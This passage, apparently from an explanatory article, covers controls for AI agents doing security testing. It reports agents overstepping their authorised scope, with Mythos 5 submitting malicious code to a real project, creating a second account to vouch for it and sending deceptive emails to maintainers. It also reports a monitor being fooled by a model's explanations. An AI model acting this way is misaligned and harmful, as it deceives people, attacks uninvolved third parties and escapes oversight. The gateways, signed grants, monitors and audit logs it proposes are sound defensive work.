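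In the most serious case, Mythos 5 searched the internet for keywords from its task and found an open-source project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code, created a second account to vouch for the code, and sent deceptive emails to the maintainers. The Institute says the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm. But in one attempt, an outsider who had become suspicious ran the code in an isolated test environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment.

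Willison finds the behaviour entirely unsurprising, given the open internet access and missing safeguards. The network let the agents reach almost anything, so only their instructions and judgement could keep them to their intended targets.

Even a very obedient model isn't enough over a long series of tests. Suppose an agent leaves its permitted scope only once in 10,000 actions. Over a run of 1,000 actions, the chance of at least one violation is about 10%:

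```
1 - 0.9999^1000 = 0.095
```

Over 100 such runs, the tester should expect about ten violations. A gateway that passes traffic only to listed addresses would block these actions, regardless of how the model assessed them. It would have stopped Opus 4.7 from reaching the real company whose name resembled its target's, and Mythos 5 from publishing its package.

A gateway has limits too. It usually identifies systems by address, and several companies' websites may share an address. The permitted site may also redirect the agent elsewhere. If the agent takes control of the toy shop's server, it can attack other systems from there, and that traffic may never pass through the tester's gateway. The shop therefore needs to restrict outgoing connections from that server as well.

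### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models after its own incidents. The company admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since resumed the tests and asked every organisation that runs them with reduced safeguards to commit to new practices.

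By default, the agent now works in a sealed environment that can connect only to the model. The tester checks the seal before every evaluation. Before the real runs begin, the tester also has the model try to break out, under close human supervision and without internet access. The model is told to stop and report if it succeeds. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and halt an agent that goes outside its scope.

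Testers must also confirm that the exercise has a solution. Agents often look for another way to finish when a target is offline or a task is impossible, as Anthropic's research model did after its target shut down.

Anthropic wants testers to write the prompt's boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and the model may treat the real systems it finds as simulated.

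OpenAI's planned framework for reporting misalignment incidents could shorten delays like the one over the Medicare portal.

### Permission that software can enforce

A written contract is no use to a program that has to decide in a fraction of a second whether to send a request. dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, proposes turning the permission into a signed digital grant. For the toy shop, it might contain this:

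```
client:   toy shop
tester:   Smith Security
targets:  shop.example, test.shop.example
actions:  read only
valid:    1 June to 5 June
```

The software around the model checks the signature, the dates, the target and the type of action before it lets the agent act. The agent can narrow the scope during a test but not widen it. If the agent finds the delivery system's address in a log, it can report the address but can't attack the system.

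In the simplest form of signing, the client and the tester share one secret key, so the tester could write and sign a new grant. Dos Santos recommends that only the client hold the key that signs grants, while the tester's software holds a different key that can only verify them.

Dos Santos tried this on NeuroSploit, an open-source testing program he had written. It rejected an altered grant and one signed with the wrong key, flagged an expired one, and dropped an unauthorised machine from the list of targets. But when he gave it a main target outside the grant, it started gathering information about that target and logged the start of the test as allowed. All 312 of the program's automated tests had passed, including 27 on permissions and scope.

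This is a good reason to keep the gateway as well, because it doesn't depend on the testing program being correct, even though the grant can express finer rules such as "read only". Dos Santos also examined material on four other systems, including PentestGPT, and found no enforced authorisation, though he cautions that their code may do more than the material describes.

### Proving a flaw without reading customers' data

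Before a test, the toy shop can add two invented customers to its database. The agent logs in as one and tries to open the other's invoice. If it succeeds, it has proved broken object access without seeing a real person's details. For SQL injection, the shop can plant an invented record that no page displays. Retrieving that record proves the flaw, and a row count then shows how much real data someone could have reached.

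An outsider who tests under a disclosure policy can't plant records, but may be able to open two accounts of their own. Where that is impossible, the tester can limit the agent to counting the rows and reading one or two records. The software running the agent should enforce this limit, since the model may otherwise retrieve more rows to make its report more convincing.

Limits on viewing records matter more with an agent than with a human tester, because an agent's tools return their results to the model as text. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company receives every record the tools return. The records may also remain in the tester's transcript after the tester deletes the saved copy. A human who views the same records on a screen leaves fewer copies.

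### Stopping an agent in time

Many existing safeguards for language models suit chat better than security testing. Rahul Dev and Nath point out that these safeguards assume human supervision, single exchanges, trusted input and text-only output. A testing agent works alone for many steps, reads text that its target controls, and turns its output directly into commands.

A person who reviews the transcript the next morning may be far too late. At its average pace, Opus 4.7 would have needed less than an hour to find the real company's site and download every user's email address. Anthropic has therefore deployed a classifier that blocks attempts to escape the test environment before they run, then ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test.

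Giving a monitor the agent's reasoning is risky, since Anthropic's monitor flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when it was given the model's explanations. A tester could run two monitors, one of which receives only the actions and the permitted scope, and stop the run if either flags an action. This would cause more false alarms, but restarting a test is easy.

The stop control also has to work from outside the agent's environment. The early version of Opus 4.6 couldn't end its own exercise because the command to end it didn't work. An operator should be able to cut the agent's connection to the model and close the gateway, both of which work without the agent's cooperation. The operator then has to clean up, because stopping the agent doesn't remove accounts it created, files it uploaded or programs it left running on the target.

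### Records that the tester can't rewrite

A 10 August letter to Anthropic, published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), complained that the company had not released the logs of its incidents. Anthropic later released the Mythos 5 transcript. A raw log may contain victims' data, working passwords and instructions for repeating the attack, so there are fair reasons not to publish everything. An independent examiner can read the full log instead, as METR is due to do for Anthropic's incidents.

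The examiner also needs to know that nobody has edited the log. A tester who controls the whole log can rebuild its hash chain after an edit, so Dos Santos proposes regularly placing the latest hash somewhere the tester can't change. The toy shop's tester could email it to the shop every hour. If the tester later rewrote Monday's log, the new hashes wouldn't match the ones emailed on Monday. NeuroSploit detected altered, missing and reordered entries, but it doesn't yet keep an outside copy of the latest hash.

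Even a perfect chain can't prove that the tester recorded everything. In the Cathedral dispute, Anthropic complains that Cathedral left activity out. Settling such a dispute requires comparing the tester's log with the target's and, ideally, with the gateway's traffic record. Any action that appears in the target's log but not in the tester's needs an explanation.

Testers also need evidence for each claim in the report. Dos Santos proposes that the software reject any finding that doesn't cite raw output, such as a server's response. Another model's agreement wouldn't count as evidence. If the output proves a flaw but not its supposed consequences, the report includes only the flaw.

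He applies the same idea to severity by giving each flaw two scores:

```
demonstrated = min(general score, cap for what the tester showed)
potential    = general score
```

Suppose the toy shop's injection flaw has a general score of 9.8 out of 10, and the cap for reading data is 7. A tester who reads 20 records and changes nothing reports a demonstrated severity of 7 and a potential severity of 9.8, so the tester has no reason to delete a customer's order to get the higher score. For Lilli, reading employees' search histories would count as demonstrated severity, while the possibility of rewriting system prompts would count as potential severity.

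### When to publish

A tester who publishes too early helps other attackers, while one who waits too long leaves users unaware of the danger. In Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the company shortens its own deadlines for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027:

| | Until the end of 2026 | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a high- or critical-severity flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
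| Publishing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Involving an outside coordinator if nobody replies | 30 days | 15 days |
| Sharing full technical details after a fix is available | 45 days | 30 days |

Anthropic reasons that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so the flaw won't stay private for 90 days. Shorter deadlines put more pressure on software maintainers, and some fixes will take longer anyway. Anthropic promises to include a patch or other mitigation where possible and to agree on extended timelines for flaws that are hard to repair, such as those in critical infrastructure. It had also let some serious reports run past its old 90-day limit.

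These deadlines mainly suit software that many organisations install. After the supplier releases a fix, each customer still has to apply it, which is a good reason for Cathedral not to name the suppliers. Lilli had only one owner, so once McKinsey had fixed it, no other customer needed time to patch. The better reason for waiting longer was to let McKinsey's investigators finish their work.

### What a disclosure should state

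A useful disclosure would let readers separate the size of the danger from what the tester did. For the toy shop, it could look like this:

| Item | Example | How someone else could check |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The shop's signed grant for two addresses, 1–5 June | Signature and date |
| Reachable data | 1,000,000 customer records | Account permissions and row count |
| Accessed data | 20 records | Database's log of commands |
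| Copied data | 5 records saved by the tester; all 20 also sent to the model's provider | Tester's files and agent's transcript |
| Changes | None | Database's log and a comparison with a backup |
| Human part | A person chose the target, restarted the agent once and confirmed the flaw | Transcript that includes the operator's messages |
| Unsuccessful work | Two earlier runs found nothing | Gateway's record |
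| Notice and repair | Tester told the shop the same day; fixed the next | Emails and a repeat test |
| Data afterwards | Tester deleted its copies on 8 June; the provider's copy expires after 30 days | Written confirmation from both |

The disclosure's line on human involvement should cover preparation as well as the attack, because a two-hour run can have "no human in the loop" even if a person spent a week choosing the target and adjusting the agent. If the shop can't determine a figure, for instance because it kept no database logs, the disclosure should list it as unknown rather than zero.

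CodeWall gave detailed counts of what was reachable at McKinsey but never said how many employees' search histories its agent had opened. The public accounts of the Cathedral test list the kinds of data the agents reached, but give no totals for what was reachable or what the agents read. Readers could judge Anthropic's "limited" and Cathedral's "absolute minimum" if both totals were published.
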